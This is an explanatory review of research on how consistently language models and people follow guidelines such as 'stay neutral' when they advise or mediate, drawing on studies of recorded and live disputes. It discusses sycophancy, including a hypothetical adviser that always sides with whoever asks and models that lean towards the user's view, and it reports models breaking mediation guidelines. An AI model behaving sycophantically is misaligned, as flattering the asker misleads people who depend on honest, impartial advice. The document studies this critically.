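# How consistently language models follow guidelines as advisers and mediators

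## What it means to apply a guideline consistently

People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, many of the questions they once took to a friend, a lawyer or a counsellor, including whether to sue, whether to apologise and who was in the wrong. Some mediators also use these models while helping parties settle disputes. Human advisers and mediators work under guidelines such as "stay neutral" or "do not propose the outcome", and organisations that deploy models often give them similar written guidelines. Researchers have begun to check whether models follow these guidelines, and whether they do so more consistently than people. "Consistently" can mean several things here, and a model that is consistent in one sense can do badly in another.

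*Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (Izumi, 2010) describes a small-claims mediation that Izumi, a law professor, watched while qualifying as a mediator in Michigan. A carpet cleaner sued two homeowners for $500, the unpaid half of a $1,000 bill for drying out a flooded basement. The homeowners refused to pay because the carpet had not dried, and they wanted their $500 deposit back. The cleaner blamed them for shutting the basement door, which he had told them to keep open. They replied that they had shut it only for a while, as they prepared food, because of the musty smell.

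Suppose a court offers a chatbot with the guideline "do not decide who is right", and ten people paste in the same account of this quarrel. If the chatbot replies every time that the homeowners should pay, its answers are consistent with each other, but all ten break the guideline. Or suppose the guideline is to judge the matter fairly, and the chatbot sides with whichever party tells the story, the cleaner or the homeowners. Each side would get the same reply however often it asked, so neither would discover that the other was getting the opposite one.

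### How a guideline reaches a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing so that, for any passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the reply to the same prompt identical every time.

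In practice, a language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked the open model Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

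The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. One person's reply therefore depends, very slightly, on how many other people are sending requests at that moment. When the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were the same. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model.

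Queens is in New York City, so the first difference between those texts was not one of substance. Anyone testing an adviser has to compare its verdicts rather than its exact wording. The engineers' fix also shows that an operator can make a model repeat itself exactly without making any of its answers more faithful to a guideline.

A model can be given a guideline in three ways. A developer can train the model to follow it by rewarding replies that respect it. A company that offers the model to the public can write it into the system prompt, a text that the software places before the conversation. Or the user can ask for it, for example, by writing "please don't take sides". In each case, the guideline works by shifting the probabilities of the next token. Everything else in the conversation shifts them too, including an aggrieved party's account of a quarrel, and nothing compares the finished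 reply with the guideline unless the operator adds a separate check.

An experiment also tests whether a model follows a guideline only if the model was given that guideline. A model that names a settlement figure after being told not to has failed to follow an instruction. Without that instruction, naming a figure shows only the model's habits, which are still worth comparing with a norm from human practice.

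### What mediators and advisers owe

American mediators have a written code, the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution. Its first principle is self-determination, which means that the parties reach a voluntary, uncoerced decision and make free and informed choices about process and outcome. A mediator must not undermine self-determination to raise a settlement rate, earn a fee or relieve pressure from court staff. The second principle is impartiality, defined as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", and a mediator who cannot remain impartial must withdraw. The code uses "shall" for what a mediator must do and "should" for what a mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons, so anyone who scores compliance has to decide whether a lapse from a "should"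 counts as a failure. The code does not have the force of law unless a court or regulator adopts it.

Nowhere does the code forbid a mediator to propose a settlement. That prohibition belongs to one style of mediation. Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, sorted mediators on a grid, and one of its two dimensions has shaped the field's vocabulary ever since. Facilitative mediators help the parties find their own settlement. Evaluative mediators assess the parties' positions and propose solutions. (The other dimension runs from a narrow to a broad definition of the problem.)

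Mediators have argued for decades about the distinction between facilitative and evaluative mediation. Kimberlee Kovach and Lela Love, whom Izumi quotes, called "evaluative mediation" an oxymoron because a mediator's assessment always favours one side. Donald Weckstein disagreed and welcomed active intervention where it fits the parties' expectations and the mediator's qualifications. Riskin (2003), in *Decisionmaking in Mediation*, proposed "directive" and "elicitive" as better terms, and Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, would drop both models as misleading. The old distinction is still useful for the narrow purpose of checking a guideline, because an observer can find and count assessments and proposals in a transcript.

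A lease dispute that the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School recounts in *AI Mediation* shows how much depends on the exact guideline. A landlord wanted $550,000 from a guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. The talks had reached an impasse, the usual word for a dispute stuck without agreement, and the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what number to propose. It gave $275,000. Sankary kept the number secret but got both sides to promise to accept it if they failed to agree. They went back to bargaining and settled at $270,000. Naming a figure is an evaluative act, so ChatGPT's reply would fail the guideline "do not propose the outcome". Yet the parties had consented to the arrangement and struck their own deal, which looks like self-determination. (Nobody seems to have asked ChatGPT a second time, so whether it would have repeated the figure is anyone's guess.)

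"Stay neutral" is even vaguer. In the essay *Is Mediator Neutrality Holding Us Back in Conflict Resolution?*, the arbitrator Hussein (2025) calls neutrality hard to define, hard to achieve and of doubtful value. Izumi reports that when Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin asked 15 mediators to define neutrality, 14 used the word "impartiality". Izumi finds four separate ideas in neutrality: no conflict of interest, equal treatment in the process, no preference about the outcome, and no prejudice against either party. A model could give both parties equal space and still push one outcome, so a claim that it "stayed neutral" means little unless the researcher says which of the four they tested.

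An adviser has a client, so the homeowners' lawyer may help them fight for their deposit, which a mediator may not do. But an adviser also owes the client candour, even when the news is unwelcome, and independent judgement, which means assessing the case on its merits rather than on the client's hopes. If the door was shut all night, the lawyer should tell the homeowners that their case is weak. American rules of professional conduct bind lawyers to both duties, while friends and strangers on the internet who give advice owe them only informally.

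Researchers who study language models call the failure of these duties sycophancy, which means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move damages the reply's "epistemic integrity", for instance its factual grounding, its scrutiny of the user's premises or its willingness to correct. Warmth alone doesn't qualify, and neither does changing an answer in the light of new evidence. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, for example if it gives unfounded praise or says nothing about a doubtful premise.

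That is a sensible boundary, but the third condition leaves much to the scorer's judgment, and Li and colleagues have so far tested the scheme on only 48 items. The sycophancy that arises in advice on personal conflicts is mostly what researchers call social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even when there is no factual claim to agree with.

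### Four measures and a worked example

Four separate measures describe how consistently an adviser follows a guideline. Adherence is the share of cases in which the response does what the guideline requires. Repeat consistency is the share of cases in which the adviser gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. Wording consistency is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer to two versions of a question that differ only in irrelevant wording, order or framing. Cross-party consistency is the share of conflicts in which it reaches the same verdict whichever party describes the conflict.

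A hypothetical test covers 100 conflicts, each with exactly one party at fault. Both parties to each conflict describe it once, which makes 200 questions. The guideline is to name the party at fault, whoever asks. Adviser X always sides with the asker. Adviser Y names the party at fault 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another and of who is asking.

| Measure | Formula | Adviser X | Adviser Y |
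|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | responses that comply ÷ responses that the guideline covers | 50% | 90% |
| Repeat consistency | matching pairs ÷ pairs of identical questions | 100% | 82% |
| Wording consistency | matching pairs ÷ pairs that differ only in irrelevant wording | 100% | 82% |
| Cross-party consistency | conflicts with one verdict from both descriptions ÷ all conflicts | 0% | 82% |

X is right whenever the innocent party asks and wrong whenever the guilty party asks, so it is right 50% of the time. It contradicts itself in all 100 conflicts, but repeating or rewording the question would not reveal this if the same party kept asking. Y's two answers match when both are right (0.9² = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1² = 0.01), so they match 82% of the time. Y is the better adviser, even though its answers vary more than X's when the same party asks again.

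X also shows why a single reply can hide sycophancy. Half of its verdicts are correct, and an innocent party who consulted it would have no reason to complain. The sycophancy becomes visible only when someone also gives X the other party's description.

Y still contradicts itself in 18 conflicts out of 100, even though it favours neither party. A contradiction therefore doesn't prove partiality, and a tester needs to compare consistency between the two parties' versions with consistency across repeated runs of the same version. Suppose the conflict is between Ann and Ben. Let *a* be the probability that the adviser blames Ann when Ann tells the story, and *b* the probability that it blames Ann when Ben tells it. Two runs of Ann's version agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², and two runs of Ben's agree with probability *b*² + (1 − *b*)². A run of Ann's version and a run of Ben's agree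 with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The average of the first two probabilities minus the third is (*a* − *b*)², which is 0 for Y and 1, the largest possible value, for X.

The gap between repeat consistency and cross-party consistency is the square of the difference between *a* and *b*, so a mild lean produces only a small gap. An adviser that blames Ann 40% of the time when she asks and 60% when Ben asks has shifted by 20 points, but its repeat consistency is 52% and its cross-party consistency is 48%. Comparing the two rates, *a* and *b*, directly is better for leans of that size.

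High cross-party consistency doesn't guarantee that an adviser applies the guideline correctly. An adviser with 90% adherence that answers both parties in 100 conflicts makes 20 errors in 200 answers. If every error falls in a different conflict, 20 conflicts get contradictory verdicts. If the errors fall in pairs, with both in the same conflict, there are no contradictions, but the adviser is wrong about ten conflicts no matter who asks. Perfect adherence doesn't guarantee a wise answer either. Lawyers use the term formalism for deciding by the stated rule alone, whatever the sympathies or consequences, and a judge who did this would score 100% even where the rule works badly.

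In real conflicts, the two parties seldom report the same facts, a complication the example leaves out. The cleaner says the door was shut, while the homeowners say it was open except for a short time. An honest adviser who hears only one account might have good reason to reach opposite verdicts depending on which one it hears. A fair cross-party test therefore has to keep the facts the same and change only who reports them. It should also compare only the verdicts, since practical advice to the two sides may properly differ.

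### How consistent people are

None of this counts against models unless people are more consistent, and people's judgements vary widely too. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called unwanted variation in judgement "noise" (The Conversation, *Daniel Kahneman on noise*). Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent the same file to two offices of a financial firm. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the median difference at one insurer was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between adjusters' payouts for identical claims. The median guess for such differences in a survey of 828 senior executives was 10%.

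These figures compare one professional with another. There is less evidence on repeat consistency, which compares a person's judgements with their own later ones. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of how reliably people repeat their own judgements and found the literature uneven and concentrated in a few fields, such as medicine, weather forecasting and business. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a scarce kidney, repeating the same scenarios over ten sessions in two weeks. On controversial scenarios, participants changed their answer about 10 to 18% of the time, with a spread between people about as large as the average. The order of presentation varied between sessions, so the result mixes repeat consistency with a little wording consistency. Still, it suggests that ordinary people are roughly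 as steady as Adviser Y, at least on hard moral choices.

Human mediators' adherence to their own standards is harder to quantify. Izumi collects several studies of it. Community mediators in neighbour disputes admitted that they were sometimes too angry with a party even to pretend to be neutral, and described such reactions as common. David Greatbatch and Robert Dingwall analysed 45 divorce-mediation sessions, covering 15 cases and three mediators, and found that the mediators steered towards outcomes they favoured. They did this mainly by making time to discuss the option they liked and letting the other one drop, which the researchers named selective facilitation. They rarely passed judgement. Three mediators are a small sample, but the finding also matters for testing models, because a check for explicit proposals alone would miss this kind of steering.

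Gary LaFree and Christine Rack compared 154 mediated civil cases with 312 adjudicated ones in New Mexico. Claimants from ethnic minorities did worse in mediation, and the disparity appeared only where at least one mediator was Anglo. The mediators may have been biased, but Rack also found in a follow-up that minority claimants bargained more softly, so it is unclear how much the mediators contributed to the disparity.

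Izumi (2017), in *Implicit Bias and Prejudice in Mediation*, concludes that mediating without bias is extraordinarily difficult and perhaps impossible. The difficulty seems well supported, but the explanation through unconscious bias is more contestable, since critics dispute how well tests of unconscious attitudes predict behaviour. In the carpet case, the homeowners were of Asian descent, the cleaner and both mediators were white, and the mediators privately accepted that the door had been shut without exploring the point with either side. Izumi suspected bias, while three colleagues who heard the story attributed the mediators' conduct to poor skill, haste and an ordinary judgement of credibility. Testing these explanations would require the same mediators to hear the same dispute with the parties' backgrounds swapped and no memory of the first hearing. Researchers can only approximate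 that experiment with people, but they can run it on a model in a few minutes.

The meaning of a result depends on which people the model is compared with. Novices, such as students or paid volunteers with brief instructions, are easy to recruit, but a model that outperforms them may still be worse than a trained mediator. Professionals are the right comparison for a court considering whether to replace or assist them, but they have their own styles. An evaluative mediator who proposes a figure under a facilitative guideline may be acting from long habit rather than making a mistake.

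On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole (AITA), readers vote on who was wrong in a personal conflict, and researchers often take the winning verdict as the human answer. Voting reduces the noise in individual judgments. If each reader were right 70% of the time, independently, a single reader would have a repeat consistency of only 58%, while a majority of 101 such readers would return the same verdict almost every time. A model that matches the crowd has therefore matched a more consistent standard than any one human adviser would set. But voting does not remove biases the readers share, and they too have usually heard only one side of the story.

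## Models and people responding to the same recorded disputes

The simplest way to compare a model with a human mediator is to give both the same written dispute and ask whether a mediator should step in and, if so, what the mediator should say. Other people then rate the two replies without knowing who wrote which. Such a comparison is nearly impossible in live mediation, because no two mediators meet the same parties in the same state of mind. However, the disputants in these studies never see either reply, so researchers can't tell whether either one would have helped.

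The question researchers ask the raters also matters. "Which message is better?" invites an overall impression. Measuring adherence requires checking each message against a stated guideline, which most researchers who have used this design did not do.

### Which message readers prefer

In an early study, *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues invented 50 four-message disputes about matters such as noisy dogs, a missing parcel and a laptop that the manufacturer refused to repair. For each dispute, a person and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, each chose one to three "intervention types" from a list of 13 in a Canadian government guide to mediation. The types include encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break and proposing solutions. The person then wrote a message with one or two sentences for each type they had chosen. GPT-4o wrote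 its own message using the person's types rather than its own, so that both messages were meant to carry out the same interventions.

GPT-4o's advantage over people was much larger in writing messages than in choosing what types of message a mediator should send. Raters preferred the model's choice of types in 22 of the 50 disputes and the person's in 19, with 9 ties, so the model's choice was rated as good or better in 31 disputes (62%). Raters found the model's messages as good or better in 84% of disputes, and better in 60%.

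The model beat the researchers themselves and six law students. None of the writers or raters had training in mediation, and none was a native English speaker, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the model. Raters often praised its smooth, clear prose and phrases such as "I completely understand", though a party in a real dispute might care less about grammar.

In one dispute, Party A asks Party B to take a picture of A off social media, and B makes fun of A. The person had chosen two types: keeping the emotions productive, and proposing a solution that meets both parties' basic interests. The person's message told B to delete the picture because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o's message suggested that B post a different picture that both of them found funny. The rater preferred GPT-4o's message, which does fit the assigned types better, since the person had ruled in A's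 favour. But both messages would fail under the guideline "do not propose the outcome", and the rating doesn't show this.

Tan and colleagues noticed that their human writers often proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault, and that raters marked them down for it. This suggests that the model overstepped a mediator's role less often, but the researchers did not count how often either side did so or check how many messages carried out the assigned types. They therefore measured preference rather than adherence. GPT-4o did at least as well as the person on "neutrality and impartiality" in 80% or more of the disputes, but these ratings also compared one message with another, so they do not establish that either was neutral.

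A second group of researchers used the KODIS corpus, a collection of recorded disputes between paid volunteers playing a buyer and a seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer believes they ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey and received a generic one, while the seller believes the listing never promised a Bryant jersey. They argue over a refund, the negative reviews they have posted about each other, and apologies. They lose a bonus if they reach an impasse. *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first reported a comparison of mediators on these transcripts, and *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), by the same group, gave a fuller account.

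The human mediators were novices recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They read a dispute one message at a time and could step in with a message at any point. OpenAI's GPT-4 worked through the disputes in the same way. Each of 106 raters then saw one of 20 disputes in which both GPT-4 and a novice had stepped in. GPT-4's intervention was chosen as likely to be more effective by 71 raters, and the novice's by 35. On ten-point scales, GPT-4 also scored higher on whether its message made a resolution more likely (7.4 to 6.3) and on timing (7.7 to 7.0).

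Two to one is a clear margin, but the 106 votes concern only 20 pairs of messages, and a few especially clumsy novices could account for much of it. The choice of disputes is a bigger problem for anyone interested in guidelines. GPT-4's prompt included a guideline to let the parties resolve the dispute on their own if possible. The best test of that guideline is a dispute in which one mediator spoke and the other kept quiet, and the raters saw none of those. Hale and colleagues also gave the novices different instructions, telling them to intervene only if they expected an impasse and paying them 50 cents for each dispute they judged correctly. GPT-4's prompt listed escalation, impasse, misunderstanding and unreasonable demands as grounds for stepping in. A novice who ignored an insult because the parties seemed likely to settle anyway would have followed the novices' instructions but broken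 GPT-4's, so this comparison did not measure adherence either.

Style may influence raters in ways that have little to do with mediation. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written replies to "flame wars", or hostile exchanges, on Reddit with messages that trained people had written for an earlier dataset. The models' replies were much longer and harder to read. On the Flesch scale, which estimates readability from the length of sentences and words, the gap was about two standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the human message would be easier to read in about 92 of 100 random pairs. The people also asked more questions and addressed the parties as "you" more often. Some of these differences may come from the conversations, because the people and the models replied to different threads. Still, with differences that large,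 a rater who has used a chatbot could often guess which message came from one, so hiding the source may not be enough to make the ratings blind.

Professionals have rarely taken part in such comparisons. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), which studies how parties prepare for mediation, is an exception. People preparing for a conflict with a roommate reported feeling broadly as well prepared in the short term whether they worked with a model-based system or a professional mediator. These self-reports don't measure whether the system or the mediator followed any guideline.

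These results provide little evidence about consistency. Tan and colleagues credit GPT-4o with "consistent and coherent interventions", and Hale and colleagues give high consistency as one reason raters preferred GPT-4, but neither group reports giving a model the same dispute twice. Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o at its default settings, where sampling makes replies vary, so a second run might well have produced different intervention types.

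Neither group tried swapping the parties either, though this would be easy with invented disputes. A researcher could exchange the labels "Party A" and "Party B", or let the other party speak first, and see whether the mediator's sympathy moved with the label. Such details may matter. GPT-4o most often chose the second, first and seventh intervention types on the list of 13, and Tan and colleagues point out that language models may lean towards options that come early. The human writers most often chose the first, fourth and second, so they may have the same tendency. Shuffling the list would have measured wording consistency for both.

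### Deciding when to step in

"Intervene only if needed" is one of the few guidelines in this research that both models and people received in some form. A mediator can break it by speaking too much or too little. Hale and colleagues examined how GPT-4 applied it in 1,782 KODIS disputes. After each exchange, the model rated the need for intervention from 1 ("definitely don't intervene") to 10. Its average rating was 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in disputes the parties resolved. It also gave higher ratings in disputes where the parties later reported more frustration.

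GPT-4 was evidently responding to relevant features of the disputes, but it is less clear that it foresaw trouble. The averages include the last exchanges of each dispute, when a deadlock may be obvious to anyone, and the ratings in failed disputes rose as the conversation went on. The ratings also don't show when GPT-4 would have decided to speak. To measure adherence from them, the researchers would have needed a cut-off and a standard for when intervention was necessary. They would also have needed the same figures for the novices, but they did not report how well the novices predicted impasses, even though they paid bonuses for correct predictions.

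In a second study, Hale and colleagues had human novices mediate 98 live jersey disputes. Parties settled 81% of the disputes in which the mediator spoke and 77% of those in which the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then removed the mediators' messages from the transcripts and asked a newer model, GPT-4o, where it would have stepped in. Novices whose timing was closer to the model's had better results. In the half of the disputes where the timing matched most closely, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The parties also felt better about the outcome, the process, themselves and the relationship.

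This finding, the most striking in the KODIS work, is easy to overinterpret. After each message, the measure of resemblance compares how many times the novice has spoken so far with how many times the model would have spoken. The distance between the two is the sum of the absolute differences in these counts. For example, a novice might speak once in a five-message conversation, after the second message. The distance is 1 if the model would have spoken once, after the third message, and 3 if it would have waited until after the fifth.

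Suppose the same novice does the same thing in two other disputes of five messages. In a calm dispute, the model would not have intervened at all, so the distance is 4. In a heated one, the model would have intervened after every message, so the distance is 11. The novice behaved the same way in both disputes but looks far less like the model in the heated one. Since GPT-4 had already proved more inclined to intervene in disputes that were heading for impasse, a large distance from the model may partly reflect the difficulty of the dispute. Longer conversations also tend to produce larger distances, and parties who can't agree may well talk for longer.

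A second measure avoids some of this by looking only at moments when the novice spoke and comparing the novice's reason for speaking, such as escalation or misunderstanding, with the model's. Agreement on reasons also went with fewer impasses, and the statistical evidence was stronger (*p* = 0.013, against 0.08 for timing). But the relationship is still a correlation, and on both measures, resemblance to the model explained no more than 12% of the variation in how the parties felt afterwards. The comparison also doesn't measure the model's adherence to guidelines, because it treats the model's behaviour as the standard. Hale and colleagues accept that only an experiment in which a model mediates between two people could settle this. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports such an experiment, run later by another group with the same jersey dispute.

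Recognising that a dispute needs a mediator may be easier than choosing when the mediator should step in. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' timing on synthetic conversations between people from different cultures. Two copies of a model played the speakers, and at a chosen turn the researchers instructed one of them to bring a clash of values into the open. Six models then read ten-turn conversations and named the single turn at which a mediator should step in. They picked the right turn between 11% and 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Most of them chose too early, and the turns they chose usually contained fewer signs of conflict than the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, chose too early in 84% of conversations. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six worse.

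Some of these errors may be harmless, since stepping in one turn before an argument hardens could be good mediation. But Claude 3.5 Haiku missed by an average of 2.4 turns in a conversation of ten. The models are also small or old by current standards. Lee and colleagues raised the accuracy of the open model Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 98% by training it on similar conversations. When they left China, Canada and Japan out of the training, its accuracy on conversations involving those countries was lower, at 84%.

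Newer models still differ widely in how often they speak. In *SoCRATES* (2026), an automated test of model mediators, each model decided whether to speak after every message from a party. Nemotron-3-120B spoke after about 15% of messages and Solar-Pro-3 after 32%. The more talkative models scored well for timeliness because a mediator that speaks often is likely to speak at the right moment, but they did not bring the parties any closer to consensus. A timing score therefore needs to penalize unnecessary interventions, or it will reward mediators for ignoring the guideline.

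### Reading the dispute and following a strategy

Many guidelines require the mediator to understand what the parties disagree about. The carpet cleaner and the homeowners disagreed about whether a door had stayed shut, which evidence could in principle have settled. If they had agreed about the door but disagreed about whether a tradesman deserves full payment when a job fails and nobody is at fault, more evidence would not have helped. A mediator who kept asking for it would have wasted everyone's time.

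In *LLMs as mediators*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2024) tested whether models can tell these two kinds of disagreement apart. They repeated an earlier experiment on people, giving its vignettes (short written scenes of a disagreement) to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asking them to rate how far each disagreement came from beliefs about what causes what, and how far from moral values. Both models distinguished the two about as well as people do. But when the parties differed over values, both models rated the disagreement as more factual and less moral than people did. GPT-4 did better overall than GPT-3.5, but it leaned this way most strongly when the rating questions used concrete language about the issue at hand.

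A mediator with this lean would tend to offer information to people who need their values acknowledged. Both models are several generations old, so newer models may not have this lean. The test measured how accurately the models diagnosed a conflict, with human ratings for comparison. It included no guideline for them to follow about what to do next, so it did not measure adherence.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, who studied flame wars on Reddit, came closer to scoring conduct against rules. For each of 737 threads, they had three leading models propose principles that a good mediator of that argument should respect. A fourth model merged the lists, and three people checked and edited the merged list. Twelve models, including some that had helped to draw up the principles, then assessed the argument and wrote messages meant to calm it. A small model, Llama 3 8B, graded the results from 1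 to 10 against the principles.

The average grades ranged from 7.8 to 8.4. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, both scored 8.21. The grader probably can't distinguish good mediation from adequate mediation, though the two models may be equally good. A more basic problem is that the models' prompts didn't include the list of principles, so the grades measure how the models mediate by default, not how well they follow the principles when given them. The researchers also had a model play the Reddit users and continue the threads after the mediator's message. They report less toxic language and fewer exclamation marks, but hardly any change in how argumentative the simulated users were.

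In this group, only Lee and colleagues measured how closely models followed guidelines they had been given, but the study had no human mediators for comparison. The guidelines were based on the psychologist Milton Bennett's theory of how people respond to cultural difference. Three of its stages are relevant here. In *denial*, a speaker doesn't notice that culture plays any part in the disagreement. In *defence*, the speaker sees "us" against "them". In *minimisation*, the speaker insists that everyone is the same underneath and treats their own customs as the standard.

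Each stage has its own strategy. In one conversation an American teenager, Kelly, wants to buy champagne for a friend's celebration, while Omar, from Mongolia, wants a traditional gift that would make his parents proud. If they are in denial, the mediator should gently suggest that culture plays a part in their disagreement. If they are in defence, the mediator should avoid cultural contrasts and stress what they share. If they are in minimisation, the mediator should help each of them see their own customs as particular to their group. A remark about common ground would be right in defence but harmful in minimisation, so a model can't score well just by being pleasant.

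The six models wrote their messages under two conditions. In one, the prompt included the stage's name, its description and the strategy. In the other, it included only the conversation. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each message from 1 to 5 on how well it carried out the strategy.

| Model | Average score without the guideline | Average score with the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.75 | 5.00 |
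| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.81 | 4.99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.34 | 4.87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.20 | 3.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.51 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.34 | 3.20 |

With the guideline, the three stronger models scored almost perfectly, but the three small ones did not. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by nearly a full point, and Lee and colleagues do not explain why. Gemma's small drop could be due to chance. Writing a guideline into the prompt works for some models, but an operator can't assume it will work for theirs.

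The near-perfect scores may also be too high. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference messages for this test and then gave them an average score of 4.94, but human annotators who read 93 such messages judged that only 74% followed the strategy. If GPT-4o-mini overrated the other models' messages as much, a human reader could still fail about one in four messages from a model that scored close to 5. The average score also can't be read as the share of messages that followed the strategy, because a 3 stands for a message that goes in the right direction but is generic or hedged.

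To find out why models do worse without the guideline, Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the speaker's stage from the internal activity of the three small models. Without the guideline, the classifiers were right about 95% of the time just before the model began to write, but only 83% of the time in the network's last layer once it had finished. With the guideline, they stayed at about 99%. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the stage but lose track of it as they write. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guideline names the stage, which makes the classifiers' job easier. Gemma's results are more telling, as they indicate that a model can register a guideline and still not act on it. With the guideline, the classifiers could read the stage from Gemma's activity perfectly, yet of its messages that contained the typical wording of any strategy,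 60% used the wrong strategy.

Simulated speakers advanced only modestly further when the model followed the strategy more closely. Lee and colleagues measured how many of Bennett's stages a speaker advanced, averaged over the rest of the conversation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's messages moved speakers forward an average of 1.28 stages without the guideline and 1.48 with it, although the guideline raised the model's score for following the strategy from 3.75 to the maximum.

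## Live experiments with models as mediators

In two experiments published in 2026, people conversed with a model, whereas no disputant in the studies of recorded disputes read what the model wrote. In one experiment, the model mediated between a buyer and a seller. In the other, it prepared one person for a negotiation, as a mediator might do before a joint session. The instructions given to the model in both experiments are public, so readers can compare them with what it did.

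### A model mediates the jersey dispute

James Hale and Jonathan Gratch, who had both worked on the earlier KODIS studies, ran the experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in the dispute over the basketball jersey, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. They used a model as the buyer because they wanted disputes that needed a mediator. Talks in KODIS usually broke down when both sides were angry, but many human buyers never showed anger. Some sellers had a model as mediator, some had a novice from the same recruitment website, and some had no mediator.

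Each seller first divided 100 points among the issues to show what mattered most to them. The buyer's points were fixed, with 57 for getting a refund and 14 for keeping its bad review of the seller online. The rest covered the seller's review of the buyer and an apology. Suppose a seller puts 20 points on refusing the refund and 60 on getting the buyer's review removed. If the seller gives the refund and the buyer deletes the review, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller gains 60. If they agree to no refund and the review stays up, the buyer gains only 14 and the seller only 20. The more the two sides' priorities differ, the more they can gain from such a trade. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points, which few real mediators can.

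The novices and the model received nearly the same written instructions. The goal was to let the parties "resolve their dispute on their own if possible" and to intervene if necessary, as in GPT-4's prompt for the recorded disputes. The grounds for intervening included those in that prompt and a request from a party. Mediators did not have to speak every turn and were to consider how recently they had spoken. The model's prompt also included instructions to be "neutral" and to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement".

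The mediator consisted of two OpenAI models. After each message, GPT-5-mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote the intervention.

| | Model mediator | Novice mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in impasse | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Trade-off suggestions, as a share of chances to speak | 38% | 7% | – |

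The experiment doesn't establish whether the model helps people settle, because the differences in impasse could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53). The model's disputes ended in impasse 11 percentage points less often than the novices', but with groups this small, the data are consistent with anything from about 30 points fewer impasses to 8 points more. Reliably detecting a true difference of 11 points would have required well over 300 disputes in each group.

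There is better evidence that the model mediator calmed the sellers down. Hale and Gratch had another model, GPT-4.1, score the emotions in each message, with the scores for a message adding up to 1. They then compared the seller's messages just before and just after each intervention. When the model mediated, negative emotion (anger, fear and sadness combined) fell from an average of 0.24 to 0.18. It did not fall significantly when novices mediated.

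Mediators tend to step in when tempers peak, and tempers often cool after a peak on their own. Hale and Gratch allowed for this by having GPT-5-mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points, so the model's messages probably had an effect. The emotion scoring is less reliable. In a check against human ratings of 50 messages, GPT-4.1's scores correlated moderately for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). A seller who is busy choosing between two offers may also write a calmer message without feeling calmer.

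The sellers probably believed that their mediator was human. Those with a model mediator waited in an online lobby for about five minutes, as if for a person to arrive, and learned about the models only in a debriefing. Hiding the model keeps prejudice against machines out of the comparison, but a court or company would normally have to tell the parties. McLaughlin (2026), reviewing the evidence in *AI and Mediation*, cites research on 6,282 people showing that empathic messages from a model make people feel heard, but significantly less so when they know a machine wrote them. The calming effect might also shrink if the parties knew their mediator was a model.

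### Did the model let the parties settle it themselves?

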